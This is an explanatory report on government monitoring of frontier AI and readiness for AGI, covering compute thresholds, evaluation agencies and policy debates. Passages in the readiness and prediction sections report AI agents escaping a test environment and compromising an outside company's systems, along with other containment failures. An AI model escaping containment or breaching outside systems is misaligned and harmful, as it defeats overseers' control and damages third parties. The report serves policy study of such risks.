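# Government AI monitoring and readiness for artificial general intelligence

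## What governments monitor in AI, and what readiness for AGI means

Governments monitor artificial intelligence (AI) to learn what the most capable systems can do, who is building them and what harm results from their use. Monitoring means measuring the same features repeatedly to detect change. For example, a ministry that asks firms every quarter whether they use AI can see how adoption changes, which a single survey would not show. Most of the public bodies that monitor advanced AI date from 2023 or later, and they developed alongside chatbots and coding assistants that a person supervises.

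Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary widely. A government ready for AGI would notice when such systems were close or already running, understand the implications, and act in time. Monitoring helps but doesn't guarantee readiness, because an agency could test every publicly released model thoroughly and publish the results, yet still miss one that a company keeps for its own research.

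### How developers make a frontier model, and where a government could look

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer buys or rents tens of thousands of specialised chips and runs them in data centres that can use about as much electricity as a town. In the first phase of training, software feeds the model an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters (billions of numbers) until it predicts that text well. In the second phase, the model becomes more useful by learning from examples of good answers and from graded attempts at tasks such as fixing a broken program. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations across both phases, measured in FLOP.

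The developer usually uses the model inside the company before releasing it to the public. During this internal deployment, staff have it write code, run experiments and prepare training data for its successor. Meanwhile, the developer's own staff, sometimes with outsiders, test whether the model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a pathogen, and engineers add safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests.

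Developers release models in one of two ways. Many leading developers keep the model on their own servers and sell access, so they can monitor its use and withdraw it. Others publish the model's parameters. Anyone with the right hardware can run such an open-weight model, and it cannot be recalled. Either way, users keep connecting the model to new tools and finding better ways to instruct it, so test results from release day become outdated.

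| Stage | What a government could observe | Possible means |
|---|---|---|
| Building capacity | Chip sales, data-centre construction, power demand | Export licences, planning and grid records, satellite images |
| Training | Training compute, the start of very large runs | Notification duties, reports from cloud providers |
| Internal deployment | How much research work the model does, accidents inside the company | Developer reports, resident inspectors, whistleblowers |
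| Testing before release | Dangerous capabilities, strength of safeguards | Access agreements, or a legal power to test |
| Release and use | Adoption, misuse, incidents, later gains in capability | Surveys, incident reports, repeated tests |

Outsiders can learn a fair amount about the first and last stages of this sequence. A satellite can photograph a data centre, and anyone with an account can test a released model. A government learns what happens in between only if the developer cooperates, an employee talks or a law compels disclosure. Those middle stages can cause harm even though the model has no customers yet. NIST, the US standards agency, now publishes practices for preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

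### What governments watch today

The US government paid for the research behind nuclear weapons and the early internet, and it employed or funded many of the people who understood that research. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), contrasts that history with AI, where private companies have led since the rise of deep learning. The report puts the US share of the world's AI computing power at 74.4 percent, and the private sector's share of the US total at almost 94 percent. A government in this position has to get from companies the kind of information it once had first-hand.

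Compute is the easiest thing for governments to monitor because chips are physical and few firms make the best ones. Some laws impose duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Training compute indicates how much a developer has invested in a model, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

Capability evaluations address that second point. They are structured tests of what a model can do, for instance in cyber attacks or biology. In May 2026 the US testing centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure abilities the safeguards would otherwise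 hide. The centre also evaluates foreign open-weight models, which it can do without anyone's permission. It evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

But a test can no longer separate new models once they all score near the top, so an agency that wants a continuous record has to build a harder test and link the two. On one set of PhD-level science questions, Egan and colleagues report scores of 36 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, 77 percent for its o1 model in 2024 and 85 percent for GPT-5 in 2025. The o1 model was the first of the three to outscore human experts.

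Governments collect information on incidents and everyday use less systematically. Some laws require developers to report serious incidents, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collects press reports of AI harms in a database. Statistical offices ask firms whether they use AI. Evidence of AI-related fraud, discrimination or job losses tends to be held by whichever agency handled those problems before AI was involved. Governments can also learn about AI systems when buying them, and NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI helps evaluate AI that federal agencies are about to buy.

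Three bodies recur in accounts of this work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models and researches their risks, but its access depends on developers' consent. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and can demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines. The American centre, part of NIST in the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes that change as a pivot away from "safety". Since autumn 2026 the centre has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

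CAISSI works by voluntary agreement. Its published remit, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to compare American systems with those of adversaries. The listed tasks do not include measuring how far AI has taken over AI research, an omission that matters for AGI, though the centre may do more than the list covers.

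The wider US policy is voluntary too. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a category of "covered frontier models". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order aims to widen national-security oversight of advanced models without requiring a licence or clearance in advance. The order's official title, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), includes the term "Artificial Intelligence", which the administration stopped using four months later.

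### "Super Intelligence" in American documents

Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every intellectual domain, a stage beyond AGI. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the president's use of the term as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing technical term. The president's reason is that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

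The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* carries the full text. Under section 3(a), the new terms cover the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives people have set, which plausibly includes a spam filter. So when an American agency writes about "SI systems", it is making no claim about how capable they are, even though the order's preamble suggests a new era.

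The order changes no statute and places no duties on companies, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) points out. It gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a federal definition of super intelligence, which only Congress could enact. If Congress did so, existing AI laws could cover more or fewer systems, and so could any monitoring based on those laws.

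For now, the new wording is mostly a nuisance to anyone following the record over time. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, report a cable that extends it to emails, speeches and job titles but preserves legal language and historical records, so old and new terms will appear together for years. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft of 24 November, uses "SI" in its title, which means AI under the order's definition. The draft concerns uplift, the extra ability a person gains by using a model.

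### Why governments cannot wait for an arrival date

AGI has no legal definition of comparable standing, and the informal definitions differ in substance. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a scale of performance on which a "competent" AGI at least matches the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. OpenAI's definition requires autonomy and is based on economically valuable work, whereas the DeepMind scale treats autonomy separately and a system could reach one of its levels in the laboratory without being put to use.

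A model might program better than nearly every engineer but lose track of a project after a week. Readers of these definitions would disagree about whether it was AGI, and more testing would not settle the disagreement. If a law took effect "when AGI arrives", whoever certified the arrival would decide when the law applied, and developers would have commercial reasons to press for a particular answer.

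A government can instead track specific components that matter whether or not a system counts as AGI. Autonomy is how long and how reliably a system works without human help. Researchers often express it as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AI research automation is the use of AI to carry out parts of AI development. It deserves separate attention because it could speed up all other AI progress and give governments less warning. Dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, can require action long before a system is general. These components may arrive at different times, and they require different decisions.

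A weakness of this approach is that a government watching only research and weapons-related abilities could miss a model that had become competent at law, accounting and management. Generality distinguishes AGI from a collection of strong specialised skills, so governments also need surveys of AI adoption and broader tests of office work. Even so, measuring each component gives officials something to act on while people still disagree about what AGI means.

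Forecasts of AGI are ambiguous in the same way. A forecaster who defines AGI as a system that passes a fixed set of tests will predict an earlier year than one who requires it to outperform leading professionals in every office occupation, even if both expect the same progress. A predicted date is therefore of little use to planners unless they know which definition the forecaster used.

Forecasters who share a definition of AGI can still disagree about whether recent progress will continue, and speed up with the automation of AI research, or stall. Egan and colleagues see the pace accelerating but consider the most threatening scenarios significantly uncertain. Because of that uncertainty, they argue for better-informed officials and a speedy response.

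No ministry can resolve this dispute, so its plans have to be tolerable whichever side is right. Preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. A government that prepares early will have to renew some tests and retrain some staff, but one that prepares late may not have time to hire specialists or pass a law.

### The parts of readiness

CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) usefully divides preparedness into situational awareness, policy agility and incident response. The paper covers advanced AI and American national security in general, with no special focus on AGI.

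Situational awareness is the ability to monitor emerging AI capabilities and risks and to understand what they imply for national security and society. The second part is easy to neglect, but a minister cannot judge what a test score means until someone explains which attacks have become easier or which defences no longer work. The report's proposals include making CAISI the lead agency on AI risks across the federal government, protecting whistleblowers, and preparing a plan for compulsory information sharing and testing in case voluntary measures prove inadequate. Egan and colleagues expect that they probably will, because transparency costs companies more over time.

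Policy agility is the ability to change rules quickly if risks materialise. CNAS recommends contingency plans for particular scenarios, a working group under the White House's science office and the National Security Council, and regular reports to Congress. Early rules rest on projections, and a wrong projection can burden a useful technology needlessly. Waiting for full evidence is also risky, because safeguards take time to develop and a disaster might come first. CNAS argues that preparation also serves those who want AI to advance, since Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set nuclear energy back by decades. It offers agility as a way to avoid both problems, but this works only if officials have settled much of the response before the evidence arrives.

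The third capacity, incident response, is the ability to contain the damage when something goes wrong. Proposals call for updated playbooks, joint exercises for companies and agencies, reviews after each incident, and contact with other countries, including adversaries. In principle, each capacity strengthens the others. For example, officials reviewing an incident may learn what their monitoring missed.

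On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated testing environment and hacked into outside systems. According to Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of CNAS, this was the first publicly known incident of its kind. Because it began during testing, which outsiders cannot observe, officials who wanted to help contain it would have had to rely on the developer or a victim to tell them.

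## The case for and against building on today's monitoring

A government preparing for AGI could extend the monitoring it already does or design something new. Extending it is cheaper, provided the existing work transfers. A monitoring function transfers if more money and staff, without a redesign, would be enough for it to inform decisions about AGI-level systems. One agency may well run some functions that transfer and others that don't.

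Many of the ideas behind today's monitoring appear in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), which predates the specialised testing bodies. In it, Whittlestone and Clark proposed a permanent public capacity to measure AI, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Jess Whittlestone worked at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark at Anthropic.

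### What Whittlestone and Clark proposed

Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads. Whittlestone and Clark thought governments' approach to AI, which was mostly to convene experts when an issue arose, was too slow and ad hoc. They distinguish monitoring from measurement, which they define as gathering information that reduces uncertainty.

Their main example is facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project audited commercial systems from companies including IBM and Microsoft, and found that accuracy varied with a person's gender and skin type. IBM updated its system in response. A year later NIST tested more than a hundred systems and found significant disparities between demographic groups. Each audit covered systems as they were at one point in time. Monitoring would mean testing the products on the market continuously, because companies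 keep updating them and a system that passes one test may fail a later one.

A government with several such series can also compare them. If tools for attacking computer systems were improving faster than tools for defending them, officials could put money into defence before the gap became serious.

The paper suggests that governments track both the capabilities and effects of AI systems already in use and the development of new capabilities. The first includes bias, reliability in unfamiliar conditions and the spread of AI across industries. For the second, governments would count research papers by field, follow scores on standard tests and record inputs such as computing power, data and funding. Inputs matter because they can change before performance does. Whittlestone and Clark give the example of language models, whose abilities grew with the compute used to train them. Officials who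 knew which companies were using large amounts of compute would have an early idea of who was about to deploy a powerful system. The paper also suggests that governments develop new kinds of oversight when they see progress towards more autonomous AI.

Some areas of AI have no ready measure of progress. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon ran an annual contest in which robots picked items off shelves, a rare source of comparable results in robotics. The company then ended it, apparently because it was disappointed with the progress. Whittlestone and Clark conclude that governments may need to pay for measurements that companies have no reason to continue.

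They want governments to choose the questions themselves and keep the core datasets and search tools in-house, even if contractors do some of the technical work. Staff who learn to analyse one kind of AI can advise other departments, and a database built for one purpose can serve another. Their main worry about implementation is a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government". To avoid that, they would start with small pilots, each designed to answer a question some department already has. One pilot would track the use of AI in particular work tasks to see how jobs are changing. Another would keep a national record of harms.

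### The limit to what a customer can see

A footnote in the paper limits governments to analysing commercially available systems and says they "would not seek to get privileged access to corporate information" beyond what an ordinary customer could expect. This limit matters a great deal for AGI, but it had advantages in 2021. It spared governments a fight over trade secrets, and AI researchers published so much that outsiders could follow the field without special access. Elsewhere, Whittlestone and Clark allow a small exception, saying that security monitoring might involve companies privately sharing information about emerging threats.

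Strictly limiting a government to customer-level monitoring would rule out most of what it would need to know about AGI. A customer cannot test an unreleased model, test a released one with its safeguards removed, or find out how much of a developer's research the model now does. If a company used its best system internally for six months before selling it, customer-level monitoring would lag the frontier by six months. If the system were speeding up research, those six months would contain more progress than the previous six.

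The approach also relied on companies continuing to publish, because Whittlestone and Clark suggested estimating training compute from research papers. But in 2023 OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a report on how the British government could monitor AI, points out that such choices leave companies to decide what officials know about cutting-edge systems.

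The institute, a British research body, borrows the definitions of measurement and monitoring from the 2021 paper but drops its limit on access. It suggests legal routes for sharing commercially sensitive information and mandatory disclosure of information such as compute. It also wants the government to ask frontier developers to notify it when they begin large training runs. Within two years, the access a customer has already looked inadequate, even for monitoring AI well short of AGI.

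### Three predictions and the record since

Whittlestone and Clark made three predictions about what would happen if governments did not act. Governments then took some action, founding the British, American and European bodies from 2023 onwards, so later events cannot fully test those predictions.

They expected companies to take advantage of weak monitoring to deploy technology that harmed others, while governments lacked the tools to respond. There has been harm, but some of it came before deployment, which the 2021 scheme would not have covered. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI as having announced serious containment failures within a few weeks of one another that summer. In OpenAI's case, AI agents (models that take actions on their own) escaped from a test environment in July and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company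 that hosts AI models. This looks more like an accident than a company exploiting lax oversight. UK AISI is itself a government monitor, so more government testing also brings some risk.

The next prediction was that companies would know more and more that governments did not, and that unpleasant surprises would lead to hurried and imprecise laws. The growing secrecy around GPT-4 supports the first half. For the second, the best evidence is a Californian bill, SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, observe that the threshold made sense in mid-2024 but was more or less obsolete by January 2025. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run behind a leading model. (That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the contrast is somewhat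 exaggerated.)

Ignorance only partly explains the mistake. Earlier drafts of SB 1047 had a definition that regulators could update, and Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed sum to reassure start-ups. California's governor vetoed the bill anyway. There has been too little federal lawmaking in the United States to call it hurried. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring developers to report safety-test results and security measures to the Commerce Department, but the government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

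Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that industry would fill the information gap with measurement schemes suited to its own interests. This has only partly come true. Public institutes and independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research now test models, but developers have had a large say in what gets documented. According to Winter and Bullock, transparency laws in California and New York essentially require companies to publish documents similar to the safety frameworks they were already producing voluntarily. Companies therefore designed the form of these documents before legislators made it compulsory. That may be a sensible place for a law to start, and it doesn't prove that the documents hide anything.

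### The argument from lead times

The best argument for building on existing monitoring is that its most useful parts take years to assemble. An agency cannot hire experienced evaluators in a month if nobody has trained any. Secure computers, contracts for handling trade secrets and working relationships with a developer's safety staff also take time. A ministry that did not ask firms about AI use in 2026 cannot go back and ask them in 2028, so it would see a high level of automation without knowing whether the level had doubled in a year or stayed flat.

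Whittlestone and Clark suspected that this accumulated expertise might be more valuable than the measurements. If so, building a test that becomes obsolete isn't necessarily a waste, because the people who built it know how to build the next one.

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI base a strategy on the point about lead times. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. This resembles a financial option, in which a buyer pays a small sum today for the right to act in future. They use the term transformative AI for AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term is defined by the technology's effects, whereas AGI is usually defined by its abilities.

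The case for building on today's monitoring assumes that transformative AI has a real chance of arriving within ten years, and that nobody knows what form it will take or how best to govern it. It also assumes that a technology that powerful, with military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight, and that the capacity to provide it takes years to build. If governments could build that capacity quickly, they would have no reason to start now and could wait and see.

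The conclusion is radical because of the sums involved. If preparation costs C and has a probability p of producing a benefit B, it is worth funding when p × B exceeds C. Winter and Bullock say that spending would be justified even with a 95 percent chance of waste, which makes p equal to 0.05, so B must be more than twenty times C. The benefit of preparing for a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would easily exceed twenty times the salaries of a few hundred officials.

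The calculation works only if preparation does little harm when it fails. Winter and Bullock therefore favour reporting duties, whistleblower protection, model testing and better hiring. They estimate that the abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Companies that commented on the proposal asked for changes but did not oppose the basic idea. A more expensive or intrusive scheme would need a stronger justification, because its possible harm would also have to be counted.

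*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) reaches a similar position without assuming that transformative AI will arrive. It argues that public institutions should design monitoring they can use whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, and should agree in advance which controls particular findings will trigger. Xavier has not tested the scheme on a real agency, so the paper supports the logic of the approach more than its practicality.

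*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Nick Marsh for the AI Futures Project, makes a more AGI-specific version of the case. The project writes scenarios about advanced AI. The post is not its official position, though it says most staff tentatively agree. Marsh argues that the US government's priorities for the next few years should be to understand what is happening and to prepare to coordinate with adversaries, chiefly China. He proposes a joint committee of Congress with a two-year life, its own specialist staff and the power to subpoena the heads of AI companies. For coordination, he wants early work on a register of AI chips and on ways to verify an international agreement, since both become harder as the number of chips grows.

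Marsh thinks that a significant share of AGI development already happens in secret, and that a government without early oversight may lose track of the frontier altogether. He therefore values early work for a different reason from Winter and Bullock, who want to preserve choices across many possible futures. Marsh worries about one future in particular, in which AI takes over AI research, and he judges each policy by whether it would help there. He is comfortable with only a few policies, and thinks that better security at data centres, which Winter and Bullock recommend, might backfire by hiding progress from outsiders.

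### Objections

Critics can accept the points about lead times and still argue that governments are training people to monitor the wrong place. They would say the gravest AGI risks begin inside a developer, where a model might speed up research or escape control before it is sold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that if governments cannot see into development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. It calls for governments to be able to act before systems can automate AI research. If AI begins to improve itself, the time left for a decision could shrink from years to months, while a statistical office may take a year to design and run a survey.

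One reply is to extend monitoring inside companies, as *The Closing Window* proposes. It calls for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, plus protection for employees who speak out. This answers the objection about location, but it means rebuilding the 2021 design. The staff and their skills may carry over, but the source of information has to change. The proposal does less to answer the objection about speed, because mandatory reports help only if they arrive and someone understands them within the shortened period.

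Monitoring can also give false reassurance. *The Closing Window* warns that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that researchers are only beginning to work out which threats to test for. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that a model can score well because the test questions were in its training data. A minister who hears that a model "passed" may relax about a danger the test did not measure. Agencies can reduce this risk by publishing what each test leaves out, but they cannot remove it, because caveats rarely reach as many people as the headline score. But a government with no tests has to rely on a developer's assurances, which can also mislead.

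The last worry is that developers can steer an agency that depends on their goodwill, perhaps without meaning to, by deciding which models and documents it sees. Whittlestone and Clark saw a related danger in technical standards, where companies might end up judging their own work, and thought the remedy was active government involvement.

Governments can also misuse the capacity. In a shorter version of the case for optionality, Bullock (2026) describes the libertarian fear that officials given a hammer will start "hallucinating nails". He and Winter answer that gathering information is a mild power and that elected politicians can supervise it. They also leave expanded emergency powers off their list. They cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government appears to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime.

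That answer is only partly convincing. Whittlestone and Clark openly wanted better information to give governments more influence over the industry, so information is hard to treat as harmless. An official who knows a company's weaknesses can pressure it without using any formal power. The objection supports legal limits on what agencies may do with the information they collect, but not keeping them ignorant, since an uninformed government can still use its emergency powers and would probably use them worse.

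### The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, doubt that AGI would cause a sudden emergency. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies and argue that new capabilities affect the economy slowly because firms have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. They also expect people to stay in control of important decisions, since organisations would require a system to succeed at small tasks before trusting it with large ones.

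Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover from it. For cyberattacks, this means finding and fixing weaknesses in hospitals and power grids, regardless of who or what might attack them. They think this does more good than trying to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, because the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread. They also reject calculations that rely on a probability such as p = 0.05, arguing that no set of similar past events or precise model supports the number. In their view, estimates of AI catastrophe are therefore personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude.

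The disagreement over monitoring, however, is narrower than it sounds. Narayanan and Kapoor list "no regret" policies that should help however AI develops, including early-warning systems, technical expertise in government, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Winter and Bullock want much the same things. The two camps differ over what to monitor. Narayanan and Kapoor want far more evidence about AI in use, and they complain that the best-known incident database depends on what journalists choose to cover. People worried about AGI put more weight on what happens inside AI developers.

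Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about gradual adoption applies least well to AI research itself. A developer can use a new model on its own code the same day, without having to persuade customers or satisfy many regulators. The OpenAI incident is ambiguous evidence for their view. Testing exposed dangerous behaviour before release, as the normal-technology view would predict, but the test also harmed an outside company. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues more broadly that slow early effects do not prove that AI will keep behaving like past technologies, but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right.

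The two men returned to the subject in 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, in which they separate misuse from economic change because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. They estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by months at most, which leaves little time to strengthen defences after a warning. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, which the US government does badly. The federal government has yet to act even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support. A government too disorganised to monitor AI well would therefore struggle to build resilience too.

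### Influenza plans and COVID-19

Arguments about whether preparing for one danger helps with another are mostly speculative, but Britain's experience is close to an experiment, because it spent years preparing for pandemic influenza and then faced a coronavirus.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* found that the government's 2011 pandemic strategy was outdated and too inflexible to adapt in 2020. The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* reported the Inquiry's conclusion that officials had prepared for the "wrong pandemic", planning for influenza without giving enough thought to other pathogens.

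The National Audit Office, Britain's public-spending watchdog, had reached a similar view in its 2021 report *The government’s preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic*. It added that the government had failed to learn important lessons from its simulation exercises. According to Civil Service World's *Government was not prepared enough for Covid pandemic, NAO finds*, officials had prioritised rare, severe diseases such as Ebola but had no specific plan for a disease like COVID-19. Nor did they have detailed plans for protecting vulnerable people at home, supporting jobs or dealing with disrupted schooling. Any severe pandemic, including influenza, might have required all of these plans, so choosing the wrong virus explains only part of the failure.

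Some of the influenza planning may have helped during the COVID-19 pandemic. A government spokesperson claimed that it had kept the National Health Service from being overwhelmed. The Canary, a left-wing news site, countered that there were widespread reports of overwhelmed hospitals during the first wave. The spokesperson's claim deserves little weight either way, because the government was defending its record and nobody can observe how hospitals would have coped without the influenza plans.

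Pandemic planning is an imperfect comparison for AI monitoring, because it concerns responding to a disease more than detecting one, and because this is a single case judged with hindsight. Still, influenza and COVID-19 are both respiratory infections, and they are more alike than a supervised chatbot and a system that can do most office work. If plans for influenza worked badly for COVID-19, governments should not assume that AI plans will carry over any better. The case supports capability-based planning, which means building abilities that are useful in many emergencies rather than writing a detailed script for the most familiar one.

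### Four questions for judging transfer

Whether today's monitoring is useful preparation for AGI is too broad a question. In influenza planning, for example, an exercise can reveal a real weakness and still change nothing if nobody acts on the result. Four narrower questions distinguish the ways a monitoring function could fail as AI approaches AGI. A function carries over only if the answer to all four is yes, though its staff and tools may be worth keeping even if it doesn't.

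1. Does the source of information still exist? Officials could once learn a model's training compute from a published paper. When developers stopped publishing the figure, the method failed however many analysts an agency employed.
2. Does the measure stay valid? A measure can go on producing numbers after it has stopped tracking what officials care about. SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have kept sorting models into two groups, but cheaper training was making the groups less meaningful.
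3. Does it arrive in time? The relevant comparison is between the delay in gathering and explaining the information and the period in which a decision could still change the outcome. A yearly survey may be quick enough for employment policy and far too slow for a model that is already improving its successor.
4. Can anyone act on it? The information has to reach a person with the authority to respond and a workable response to choose. Britain's pandemic exercises produced lessons well before 2020, and the government had not put them into practice when the virus arrived.

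## Tracking chips, data centres and training runs

Developers need chips, buildings and electricity to train a frontier model, even if they stop publishing papers. A few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and those factories rely on a handful of suppliers for fast memory and for the machines that print the circuits. *The Closing Window* points out that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Their power use makes them hard to hide.

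In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone quote a British government white paper that describes compute as "much easier to assess and govern" than data or talent. Writing after OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4, they proposed that developers voluntarily send the government a report, ideally at least a month before training a large model. The report would give the expected compute and the number, type and location of the chips. They thought three people could run a pilot.

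A register of chips and data centres shows how much computing a company could do, and a training report shows how it plans to use some of that capacity. Laws so far have focused on training.

### From an estimate to a notification

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

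Developers can estimate their compute in two ways, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain. One method counts hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute (C) is the number of chips (N) multiplied by the running time in seconds (L), each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second (H), and the share of that speed the run achieves (U). One example in the guidelines uses Nvidia's H100 chip, assumed to run at 50 percent of its peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

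The other method works from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of words the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes just over 10^25 FLOP. A regulator that knows the size of a cluster could use the hardware formula to check a figure the developer calculated from the design.

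Developers are supposed to make the estimate before the main training run. If it exceeds the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure and explaining how they reached it. The Commission can therefore learn of a model months before there is anything to test. It accepts an error of up to 30 percent in the estimate. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting, because any later training it does on the model adds to the total.

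The developer of a model that crosses the compute threshold can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model that used less compute. The Commission's *Article 52* page adds that it can also designate a model it discovers without a notification, and it must publish a list of models with systemic risk. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that do not comply.

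The notified figure leaves out much of the compute a developer uses. Developers have to count the compute that generates private training data, even if they discard most of the data. But they can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, exploratory research and the training of a "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from a larger one.

### The American rule that never took effect

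The reporting rule that the US government abandoned was broader than the EU's. It came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security wanted quarterly reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on large computing clusters. Companies would have had to include their plans for the next six months, and the bureau would then have sent them questions. Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) reported that the bureau based the rule on the Defense Production Act and had already sent some developers a compulsory survey.

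The cluster threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed. Running at half that speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in 23 days, so the two thresholds covered roughly the same companies. But their coverage would have diverged over time, because a company would have had to report a large cluster even if it did no training on it.

### How fast a threshold wears out

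Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, and efficiency improves by a factor g each year. After t years the capability needs 10^26 / g^t. It needs only 10^25 when g^t = 10, which gives

t = ln 10 / ln g

The result depends heavily on g, which researchers do not know well. *The Closing Window* cites estimates from 3 to 60. Measuring g requires deciding when an old model and a newer one are equally capable, and the answer can change with the test. The table below uses 6 as an illustrative value.

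| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Time for the requirement to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | Requirement after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 60x | under 7 months | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP |

At 6x, a capability that once needed the largest training runs would, after three years, need less compute than one of the one-billion-parameter models in the Commission's annex. Any trend is unlikely to hold so steadily, and some capabilities may always need a large model. Still, even the slowest rate is fast compared with the pace of legislation.

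The main complaint in Brussels has been that the EU's threshold is too low. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Act requires the European Commission to update the threshold when necessary, and the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes it as "currently under review".

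Both complaints about the threshold can be right, because it is used to find two kinds of model. The Act is meant to cover models that match the most advanced ones of the day, so the threshold has to rise as developers spend more. But a model that can help someone attack a power grid is no less dangerous once better models exist, and building one takes less compute each year, so a threshold meant to catch such models would have to fall. A government that raises its threshold to follow the frontier therefore needs some other way to find dangerous models that took less compute to build.

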